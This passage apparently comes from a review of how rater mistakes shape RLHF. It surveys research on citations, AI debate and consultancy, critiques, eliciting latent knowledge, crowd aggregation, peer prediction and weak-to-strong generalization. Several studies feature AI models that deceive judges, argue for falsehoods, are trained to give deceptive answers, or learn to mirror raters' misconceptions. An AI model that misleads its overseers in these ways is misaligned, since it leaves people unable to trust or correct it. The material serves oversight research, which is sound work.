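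Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in a small test on 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a skeptical question, a neutral one and one that assumed the belief was true. The model seemed to answer the last kind inaccurately more often, although 60 questions are too few to be sure. A rater who shares the false assumption would then see a sourced answer that agrees with them.

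Stricter rules about sources might help, but they can fail too. *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, a student research project by Dunn, describes attempts to fool a series of increasingly demanding rules. The toughest required several reputable sources plus another that the rater had found independently. The claim that scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition (paranormal knowledge of the future) passed even this rule. Dunn found apparent support for it in the *Encyclopedia Britannica*, a Canadian news article and books by two academics. Dunn was looking for failures, and counted a source as supportive if a reader could reasonably take it that way, so the example doesn't show how often the rule would fail. But it suggests that the rule is particularly weak against popular myths. Believers in precognition use the word more than skeptics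 do, so a rater who searches for it will mostly find believers.

Automatic fact-checkers that rely on search have the same limitation. *FactAlign* (2024) scored long AI answers with a version of SAFE that searches Wikipedia instead of Google. SAFE looks up the claims in an answer and counts how many the search results support. The Wikipedia version's counts correlated with the original's at 0.93 for supported claims but only 0.82 for unsupported ones, so the verdict on some claims evidently depends on where the program searches. Such a program could save developers the cost of raters, but it too measures support, and many sources may support a common misconception.

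### Passages and explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much sources improve a rater's accuracy, which neither WebGPT nor Dunn's project did. It used claims from a game in which people write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. Eighty crowd workers each judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups each saw something in addition: ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation that included a verdict, both of these, or a pair of ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against the claim.

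Workers were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with a single explanation. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, and reading the explanation took one minute. ChatGPT based its explanations on the same passages, but its verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims. The table separates those claims from the rest.

| What workers saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
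|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Unaided workers did little better than chance, so most probably knew little about these claims. Both aids helped. The passages gave workers something to check the claim against, while a single explanation mostly gave them a verdict to adopt. At the rates in the table, explanations lead to better judgments than passages only if their verdicts are right more than about 70% of the time.

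The condition with explanations for and against comes closest to comparing two answers from the same model. Its overall accuracy works out to roughly 69%, better than judging unaided but no better than reading the passages. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins, ChatGPT's explanation against it correctly ranked him fifth, while its explanation for it repeated that he was third. A reader who doesn't know the ranking can't tell from the two explanations which number is wrong, but a passage containing the ranking would show which is correct.

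Even the 69% may overstate how well this kind of aid works, because ChatGPT often failed to argue for the false side. In about 27% of their written reasons, workers mentioned that both explanations reached the same answer. A model that argued more skillfully for falsehoods would remove this clue.

Workers who saw the passages beside a single explanation took as long as those who saw only the passages. When the explanation was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for the passages-only group. With 16 people in each group, this difference may be chance, but there is no sign that workers reliably used the passages to catch the explanation's mistakes.

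Si and colleagues did not record what workers believed beforehand, but some of the workers' written reasons give clues. When workers rejected a correct explanation, they most often cited personal knowledge or a guess. One claimed to remember from a tour of Alcatraz that the prison had a music room for well-behaved inmates. The prison had no such room, but the explanation did not change the worker's mind. Misinformed raters may often reject correct explanations in this way.

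### Critiques

Leike's plan for supervising stronger models depended on giving raters critiques, which point out what is wrong with an answer, and Leike helped run the first test of this at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), contractors looked for flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Those who also saw critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws. Some summaries contained flaws that people had planted to mislead the reader, and contractors with critiques found these 50% more often.

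In one example, a model summarized a story about a hard-working king as taking place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention that the story is set in a video game. Anyone can confirm this from the story, which ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so a reader who looked in the right place could have spotted the omission without the critique. Critiques should also help a rater who could check an answer but hasn't thought to, like the careless people who solved the bat-and-ball puzzle only after hearing that 10 cents was wrong.

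A rater who has no text to check a critique against must take it on trust, unless it appeals to something they already know. A model can also criticize the true answer. If it objected that "nearly all of it" contradicts what everybody knows, a misinformed rater would readily agree. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to produce a critique even of a perfect answer and used a separate score to estimate whether the critique was worth showing.

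Their main results also measure how many flaws people found, not how often they preferred the better summary. Finding more flaws in a false answer should help raters reject it, but the benefit could disappear if critiques also made them find more supposed flaws in true answers. So the 50% improvement can't be compared with the accuracy gains Si and colleagues measured.

### Debates about a text the judge has not read

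In a debate, each answer has an advocate who also criticizes the other answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI models could debate in front of a human judge, who would decide which was right. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If so, training models to win debates should also train them to tell the truth.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since in both a non-expert judges an expert they can't trust.

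Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, to take turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Each question came with one right and one wrong answer, and debaters could support their case with short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one person who had read the story argued for a single answer. When GPT-4 did the arguing instead of humans, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate had no advantage.

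GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges when it acted as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases. Debate therefore seems to become more valuable as experts get better at deception, which matters for current models.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by having the model write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. The questions again concerned stories that the judges had not read. Judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who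 read a finished debate. In further tests with AI judges, selecting for more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate after debates but less accurate after consultancies.

These are very large gains, but the judges were uninformed by design. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Judges would have had no earlier false beliefs about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Even so, Michael and colleagues attributed 29% of the judges' wrong decisions partly to the dishonest debater playing on a false intuition.

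The verified quotations also helped the judges a great deal. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. The quotations turned a question the judge could not answer into one about how to interpret a few genuine sentences. For a question about the brain, a debater could quote a neurology textbook, but the judge would have to trust the textbook, and the opponent could quote another book.

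### Debates about claims the judge already has a view on

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges with strong views on the subject of the debate. From a survey of 650 Americans, they selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Judges first said whether they thought a claim was true, then read GPT-4o's arguments and questioned it over three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then judged the claim again. The 121 claims included statements about treatments, masks and how the virus spreads. GPT-4o could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages, and the researchers told it that winning mattered more than complete honesty.

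Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher after a debate than after a consultancy. For skeptics the difference was 4.7 points, which is not statistically significant. Measured from where judges started, debate improved accuracy almost equally in the two groups, by 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for skeptics. The advantage of debate over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

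The last two columns of the table, worked out from the reported sessions, show how judges changed their minds.

| Judges and aid | Right before | Right after | Corrected, of those first wrong | Misled, of those first right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64% | 71% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63% | 56% | 42% | 36% |
| Skeptical, debate | 62% | 69% | 46% | 17% |
| Skeptical, consultancy | 59% | 64% | 49% | 25% |

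Debate was about as good as consultancy, in which judges hear from a consultant of unknown honesty, at getting them to accept truths they had rejected. Its whole advantage was that it misled fewer of the judges who had been right, which is still valuable.

Consultants arguing for the truth changed the minds of 75% of the judges who had been wrong, while those arguing for a falsehood misled 51% of the judges who had been right. In debates, where judges heard both sides, the corresponding figures were 45% and 15%. Hearing the opposing case made true arguments less persuasive, but it weakened false ones considerably more. This helps answer a question left open by Jones and colleagues' experiment, in which students heard only one side.

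Confident judges were harder to correct. Debate corrected 62% of initially wrong judges whose confidence was below 40 out of 100, 50% of those between 40 and 70, and 33% of those above 70. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters begin by believing a myth, the other 20 know the truth, and debate changes minds at the rates for each level of confidence. The truth would get about 67 votes if all the raters had low confidence, 56 if they had moderate confidence, and only 44 if they had high confidence. This assumes that debate works as well on claims that most people get wrong as on other claims, which is probably optimistic.

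The skeptics started only two points behind the mainstream judges, because many of the claims had little to do with the beliefs that divided the two groups. For example, whether someone believes the virus was man-made has no bearing on whether men have more antibodies than women after exposure. The equal gains therefore show that debate can help people who distrust mainstream views on a subject, but not that it can overturn the beliefs behind that distrust.

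The comparison with consultancy has another weakness. The debates came after the consultancy sessions, and their judges were 51 of the original 68, chosen partly for thoughtful engagement and well-explained reasoning. Practice and selection may account for some of debate's advantage, although judges' accuracy before the two kinds of session was similar. Rahman and colleagues also tested 184 claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so they have no evidence on whether debate helps people with misconceptions about the climate.

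A newer experiment used more capable debaters. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and asked each about one of ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. About half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Participants then chose between two more specific statements about, for instance, whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing supersonic market or supported early research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debates did not use verified quotations or a text hidden from the participants.

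Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51% before and 49% after. In a vote on a single question, the change under debate would turn a majority for the false answer into a majority for the true one. But the percentages imply only about 90 judges in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy, so the 58% is not clearly better than guessing, and the difference in final accuracy between the two conditions could be chance. Debate may have looked better partly because its judges happened to start lower.

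Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges learned something more general. Some judges read the debate about American policy and then had to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. About 58% of them chose correctly, the same as when the question matched the debate, but again this was not reliably better than guessing. If the effect is real, debate can correct the belief behind an error as well as the error. That would especially help misinformed raters, who are likely to make several mistakes for the same reason.

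However, many of these judges probably didn't hold their false beliefs firmly. They had to pick one of two general statements about an unfamiliar subject, so some of the false beliefs must have been guesses. The experiment is good evidence that people can revise such guesses after reading a debate, but it doesn't test whether they would revise a false belief they had held for decades, such as that we use only 10% of our brains.

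Combining judges' votes added little accuracy after the debates. Majority votes rose from 43% correct before the debates to 62.5% afterward, the largest gain among the unweighted methods, but the same judges were individually right about 61% of the time after the debates. If three judges of that accuracy made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. The shortfall could be due to chance or to misconceptions the judges shared.

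## Which rater errors training averages out

Some rater errors are random and differ from one rater to the next, so most raters are still right on any given question. Other errors are systematic, and so many raters share them that the majority is wrong on some questions. Training moves the policy toward the answer most raters prefer, so it removes much of the random error and makes the systematic error worse.

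### Ninety ordinary questions and ten counterintuitive ones

Take 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer. On 90 ordinary questions, 70% of raters choose the true answer. On the other ten, which are counterintuitive, only 30% do. The raters' overall accuracy is 66%.

A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the true answer 0.85 higher than the false one on every ordinary question, since ln(70/30) = 0.85, and 0.85 lower on every counterintuitive question. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, as before, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring answer more than 99.9% of the time. It gets 90 of 100 questions right, far more than its raters do, but gets all ten counterintuitive ones wrong.

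| Questions | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Model that fits the raters exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| Counterintuitive | 30% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| All | 66% | 77% | 89% | 90% |

Each extra rater makes the majority less likely to be right on the counterintuitive questions. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and conclude that hiring more raters steadily improves the labels.

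Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) describe a real case with similar numbers in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 20th-century artworks. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge again for every voter.

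A model can average out random errors even if each question gets only one rating. About 34 labels in 100 will then be wrong, but a model that can't memorize them all has to fit patterns that hold across many questions, and random mistakes don't form such patterns. Misconceptions often cause related errors across questions. For example, a rater who believes we use only 10% of our brains will probably also prefer an answer about how to unlock the other 90%.

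### Learning the truth or learning what raters believe

The model in the table fits its raters exactly, but a real model might generalize differently. Suppose it learns from the ordinary questions that 70% of raters choose the true answer, and applies this "truth rule" to the counterintuitive questions too. It would then be right on all 100 questions. The alternative is the "belief rule", under which 70% of raters choose whichever answer most people believe. The two rules make the same predictions on the 90 ordinary questions.

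*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) draws this distinction for an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a security camera will show, which may require working out that a thief will tamper with the camera. Its developers train an extra component to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using answers from people who have watched the video. This component could become a "direct translator", which puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers until something fools the people watching.

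Christiano and colleagues point out that any human mistake in the training data favors the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator doesn't. The worked example shows by how much. On counterintuitive questions, where 30% of raters choose the truth, the reward model's average training losses, measured in units called nats, are

truth rule: −(0.3 × ln 0.7 + 0.7 × ln 0.3) = 0.95

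belief rule: −(0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7) = 0.61

The belief rule is therefore better by 0.34 nats per counterintuitive comparison. Only one comparison in ten is counterintuitive, so its advantage across all comparisons averages 0.034 nats. Over 33,000 comparisons, one for each prompt in InstructGPT's ranking data, the total is about 1,100 nats.

#### When the truth rule could still win

More data of the same kind favors the belief rule, unless the truth rule is much simpler for the model to learn. A rough comparison assumes that each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves the model's chance of learning it. An advantage of 1,100 nats then offsets about 1,600 bits of extra complexity, roughly the size of 200 characters of text.

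A list of misconceptions would improve the model's fit by only 0.05 bits per comparison, which is too little to justify storing the list. If the misconceptions followed no pattern, marking which tenth of the questions were counterintuitive would take about 0.47 bits per question, so each question would have to appear in about ten comparisons before the list saved more bits than it used. A model that can't distinguish counterintuitive questions from ordinary ones does best by predicting that 66% of raters will choose the true answer on every question, so it favors the true answer every time. Having less information about what people get wrong could therefore make a model more truthful, provided it can distinguish true answers from false ones.

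A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, which contains popular myths as well as their corrections, so it may need very little extra information to predict what raters believe. Christiano and colleagues likewise expect a capable predictor to contain a good model of human behavior that the human simulator could reuse. But the model may also have learned which claims are true. We can't calculate which rule is simpler for a particular model, so we need experiments with trained models to find out.

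Removing every mistake from the ratings would also not determine which rule the model learns, because both rules would then fit the data equally well. The outcome would depend on which kind of rule training tends to find. Christiano and colleagues consider this a harder problem than errors in the data, which they think can be dealt with in many promising ways. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, or have an AI critic point out how that person might be mistaken. They could also find and recheck the few training examples that most influence the model's behavior.

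These remedies suit data that already has very few errors. Christiano and colleagues discuss error rates of one in 10,000 and even one in a billion. In the worked example, raters choose a false answer to a counterintuitive question in 7% of all comparisons and make random mistakes in another 27%, so the errors on counterintuitive questions are hardly outliers. Penalizing only confident judgments also does little about raters who are confidently misinformed.

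A more direct remedy is to have experts relabel some of the counterintuitive comparisons. If they corrected more than two in seven of the wrong labels, most labels on those questions would be right, and the truth rule would fit better than the belief rule. Christiano and colleagues object to a similar proposal because the model may only learn to simulate a better-informed person. That is a serious problem if the AI has learned things no human knows. For popular misconceptions, simulating an expert would be enough, since a simulated neurologist would give the right answer about the brain.

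### How often real majorities are wrong

The worked example assumes that the majority is wrong on 10% of questions, but in one large dataset it was wrong on about 30%. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) had 376 Americans judge 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, on subjects from science to sports. For each claim, such as "The first handheld digital calculator was manufactured in the 1960s", participants had 20 seconds to mark the probability that it was true.

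Individuals were right 62% of the time on average. If everyone had a 62% chance of being right on every claim and made mistakes independently, a majority of 100 people would be right about 99% of the time. But majority votes leveled off at around 70% accuracy with ten or more people. Most of the remaining errors must be systematic, meaning that more than half of the participants leaned the wrong way.

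The 30% doesn't apply directly to ratings of AI answers. Stinson and colleagues wrote the claims themselves, and people presumably ask chatbots many easier questions. Participants also judged each claim without seeing a competing answer or an explanation. A majority can also be wrong without holding a misconception, because people who know nothing about a subject can still guess in the same direction.

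#### Counting confidence

A majority vote doesn't account for how sure people are. Suppose one person gives a true claim a 99% probability and two others give it 30%. The majority calls it false, but the average probability is 53%, so the averaged answer is correct. In the dataset, averaging raised accuracy to about 73% with ten ratings per claim and 75% with a hundred.

Averaging log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), gives extreme judgments more weight than averaging probabilities does. If one person says 99% and three say 30%, the average probability is 47%, but the average log odds correspond to 63%. Averaging log odds was right about 77% of the time with 50 or more ratings per claim.

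Raters' confidence is more useful when developers know which raters' confidence to trust. Stinson and colleagues used 600 claims with known answers to estimate how overconfident or biased each participant was, then corrected that person's ratings of the other 600 claims. Accuracy rose to about 82%. Applying the same correction to everyone didn't improve accuracy, so the gain came from accounting for differences between people.

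#### Finding reliable raters without an answer key

Stinson and colleagues did as well, at about 83%, without using any known answers. Their method starts with a provisional verdict on each claim, uses those verdicts to estimate how each person tends to rate true and false claims, and then uses the estimates to revise the verdicts. It repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing.

A method of this kind can overrule the majority using only the participants' judgments. A simplified version for yes-or-no votes shows how. Suppose that in the worked example the same 30 raters in every 100 are right on every question, counterintuitive or ordinary. The other 70 must then be right on about 57% of the ordinary questions and wrong on all the counterintuitive ones.

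If the majority's answers are provisionally treated as correct, the 30 informed raters agree with them on 90% of questions and the others on 61%. If each vote is weighted in proportion to the log odds of its rater's agreement rate, an informed vote has a weight of 2.2 and any other vote 0.47. On a counterintuitive question, the correct answer now wins the weighted vote by about 66 to 33.

Weighting raters by their records works only if the people who know the surprising answers also do better on ordinary questions. If different raters were right each time, they would all have similar records, and weighting would change nothing. Even general knowledge of the subject can be a poor guide to who is right. In Dekker and colleagues' survey, the best-informed teachers believed slightly more myths, so giving them extra weight could have made the result worse.

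A method that overturns wrong majorities must also avoid overturning right ones, which are nine times as common in the worked example. Overturning 80% of the wrong majorities and 5% of the right ones would raise accuracy from 90% to 93.5%. If the method still overturned 80% of the wrong ones but also 10% of the right ones, accuracy would fall to 89%.

### Choosing the answer that is more popular than people expect

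Voters' confidence can't always show that the majority is wrong, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Prelec and colleagues prove this with the questions "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" and "Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina?" Most people say yes to both, but Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg. In the proof, two-thirds of voters say yes to each question with a confidence of 2/3, and the rest say no with a confidence of 5/6. The votes and confidence levels are therefore the same for both questions, even though the correct answers differ.

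Prelec and colleagues therefore also ask people how they expect others to vote. They then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

To see why this might work, suppose that 60% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. Everyone knows these two percentages but not which situation they are in, so they predict a "yes" vote somewhere between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual "yes" vote is 60%. More people than predicted say "no", which makes it the surprisingly popular answer as well as the correct one.

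The rule seems well suited to the question about the brain. Under the earlier assumptions, 61 of 100 British teachers would choose the myth and 39 the truth. Many people who accept the myth have probably never heard anyone dispute it, while those who reject it often know it is popular. Suppose the 61 expect 80% of teachers to choose the myth and the 39 expect 70%. The average prediction is then about 76%, but only 61% choose the myth, so the rule selects the truth.

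Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% in the general-knowledge study, the only one that used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The average prediction was close to an even split for 81% of the general-knowledge questions, compared with 22% in the other studies, which gave the rule fewer chances to overturn the majority. The 14% reduction is probably the better guide to what developers could expect from paid raters.

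People who find the prediction too hard may say 50%, which moves the result back toward an ordinary majority vote. In the teacher example, the myth would win again if about 60% of the teachers did this.

The rule can also promote fringe beliefs. Suppose 10 people in 100 believe a conspiracy theory and expect 15% to agree with them, while the other 90 have barely heard of it and expect 2%. The average prediction is about 3%, so the theory is surprisingly popular at 10%, and the rule selects it. Prelec and colleagues exclude such cases from their proof by assuming that everyone knows how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false. The proof also guarantees only the best answer given what the respondents collectively know, so the rule can't correct a myth if none of them has evidence against it.

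### Peer prediction

A person who knows the right answer can often guess what mistake others will make. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses this to train language models without known answers. In a talk about the method, Qiu and colleagues give the example of a small circle that rolls once around a circle three times as wide. Most people think the small circle turns three times, but it turns four times. Even the people who wrote the question for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, got it wrong in 1982. If Alice says four and predicts that Bob will say three, while Bob says three and predicts that Alice will too, Alice is probably better informed.

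Methods that reward people for answers that help predict other people's answers are called peer prediction. In the version Qiu and colleagues use, a separate model predicts Bob's answer before and after seeing Alice's. Alice's score is

ln(probability of Bob's answer after seeing Alice's) − ln(probability of Bob's answer before)

If Alice's answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the score is 0.69. The score counts only what an answer adds to the prediction, so a popular myth that everybody expects adds little, even though one person's myth is a good clue that the next person will repeat it. In the idealized Philadelphia question from Prelec and colleagues' proof, the formula gives an average score of about +0.08 to the correct "no" and −0.03 to the popular "yes" if the predicting model is given how people would vote in each situation.

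Qiu and colleagues first trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to give deceptive answers, then tested the method on it. They collected several answers to each question, scored them by peer prediction and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. This restored most of the accuracy that the deceptive training had removed, although the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Using direct ratings from a judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

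This is an impressive result for a very weak supervisor, but the model had known many of the answers before the researchers taught it to deceive. The same training made little difference to a Llama that had not been taught to deceive. So the experiment shows that peer prediction can get a model to report what it already knows, but does not show that it can correct a misconception the models share. The questions came from general tests of mathematics, science and other subjects, not from collections of myths.

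The mathematical guarantee is also about honesty. A participant does best by reporting its actual belief if the others do the same, so one that believes the myth will report the myth. The simplest version assumes that everyone starts with the same expectations about how answers relate to one another. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied enough group can approximately replace this assumption, but they leave open what happens if participants collude.

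### Modeling what raters believe

The methods so far try to extract the truth from several people's answers. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead propose using ratings to learn what raters want, while allowing for what raters wrongly believe. They give the example of an early experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but raters thought it was holding the ball and approved. Developers who know this can treat the approval as a reward for grasping the ball instead of for blocking the view.

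Lang and Forré describe an answer or action by its features, such as being true or being clear. They assume that

rating = sum over features of (how strongly the rater believes the feature is present × how much they value it)

Developers should weigh an answer's features as the rater does, but score each feature by how strongly the answer really has it. Suppose a rater gives an answer three points for being true and one for being clear. If the rater believes that we use only 10% of our brains, a clear statement of the myth gets four points and a clear statement of the truth gets one. A model trained on these ratings in the ordinary way would learn to prefer the myth. A developer who knows about the misconception can infer from the same ratings that truth is worth three points to this rater, and give those points to the true answer instead.

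The inference fails if two features always go together in the rater's mind. If the rater thinks every familiar answer is true and every unfamiliar one is false, the ratings would look the same whether the rater valued truth or familiarity. To tell which, the developer would need ratings of answers that the rater finds unfamiliar but believes, or familiar but disbelieves. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs about the examples vary enough to cover all combinations of features that can occur.

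Because nobody can write down everything a rater believes, Lang and Forré propose using a broader model. It is sufficient if it can represent the rater's real beliefs and values, along with many others, and if the ratings still determine what to reward. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, but their paper is purely theoretical.

Even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs, the developer still needs to know which answer is true. A developer who had to look up every answer would gain little from the ratings, so in practice this information would have to come from the AI model itself. The developer would need to read out what the AI has learned about the brain separately from what it has learned about people's opinions of the brain. This is the same problem as training a direct translator instead of a human simulator.

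## Experiments comparing trained models with the people who rated them

A model trained on labels that are mostly correct but include some mistakes may learn to answer correctly, or it may learn to predict the labels its supervisor would give, including the mistakes. Researchers can tell which by scoring both the model and the supervisor against reference labels, which the experiment treats as correct. The ideal test would use human raters and questions that most people get wrong. Many researchers replace the raters with a small AI model because its labels cost less than human labels and they can choose its accuracy.

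### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined a measure that later experiments have adopted. It compares the accuracy of the supervisor, the accuracy of a stronger model trained only on the supervisor's labels (the student), and the accuracy that the same strong model reaches when trained on reference labels (the ceiling):

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

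If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 70% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a score of 0.5. A student that is no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes scores 1.

A student can score high and still get counterintuitive questions wrong. In the earlier example with 90 ordinary questions and ten counterintuitive ones, the raters were right 66% of the time. The model was right 90% of the time because it got every ordinary question right and every counterintuitive one wrong. With a ceiling of 100%, it recovered 0.71 of the gap.

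A student model can also surpass a teacher that starts out more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. It attributes the gain to differences in the two models' knowledge. The teacher's labels show the student what the task is, and the student adds knowledge of its own.

### Small models as supervisors

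Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, including Jan Leike, trained small models from the GPT-4 family on reference labels, had them label new examples, and trained larger models from the same family on those labels. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

The results varied greatly by task. On 22 sets of language questions about subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

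The poor result on that last task is discouraging because the task is the closest to RLHF. However, its reference labels were the choices of ChatGPT's human raters, so full recovery would have meant predicting people's preferences as well as a model trained on them directly. This part of the experiment therefore could not show a model surpassing people.

Burns and colleagues improved recovery on the language questions by adding a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term could let a student that leaned toward "nearly all of it" keep that answer despite labels favoring the 10% myth, but it would presumably also make a student that leaned toward the myth more confident in it.

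No method worked in every setting. For predicting preferences, first training the student on the text of the answers, without showing it which ones people preferred, raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping the training at the best moment brought the total to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required the reference labels, which a developer would not have.

Stopping early helped because students with much weaker supervisors often improved, then got worse well before they had seen all the data once. They seem to have learned the intended task first and the supervisor's errors later. This fits the earlier calculation that more data of the same kind favors a rule that reproduces raters' mistakes.

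### Which errors students copy

A student that was always right would agree with a 60%-accurate supervisor on 60% of the questions. Burns and colleagues found that students usually agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them, even though a larger model should be better able to fit whatever labels it is trained on. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble reproducing the errors of smaller models.

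The researchers also tested other kinds of error. In one experiment on science questions, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions perfectly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped labels at random to produce the same error rate, the student did far better than its labels. The results differed because the supervisor's errors were systematic and the flipped labels' errors were random.

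The most extreme test added the supervisor's verdict to each question, using text such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?", so the student could predict every label by reading it. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002. With the added confidence term, it fell from 0.8 to about 0.05.

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic, because a language model can probably copy human misconceptions more easily than a small model's mistakes. Their student models were pretrained to predict human text, which contains many such misconceptions, and not the output of small models.

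Their second reason for caution is that pretraining text probably contained questions much like the ones in their tests. To check whether this fully explained their results, they used an old image classifier to supervise a newer model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The classifier was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap between the classifier and the ceiling. This shows that a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining. On popular misconceptions, though, real models do have the advantage of having read the answers, since many websites debunk the brain myth.

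Theoretical work supports the idea that weak labels mostly bring out what a model has already learned. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training on a weak supervisor's labels can draw out features from pretraining. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) suggests a limit, finding that recovery fell steadily as the gap between the supervisor and the student's ceiling widened.

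### Reward models and human raters

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared a reward model with the people whose ratings had trained it. Paid raters chose between AI-written summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers judged some of the same pairs. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

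The raters did so well partly because the researchers had trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. The figures measure agreement with the researchers on a partly subjective task, so a rater who scored 77% was not necessarily wrong about the other 23%. But the researchers' judgments still provide a common standard for comparing the raters with the models.

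| Who or what chose the summary | Agreement with researchers |
|---|---|
| Smaller reward model (1.3 billion parameters) | 72% |
| One rater | 78% |
| Larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Three or more raters combined | 84% |

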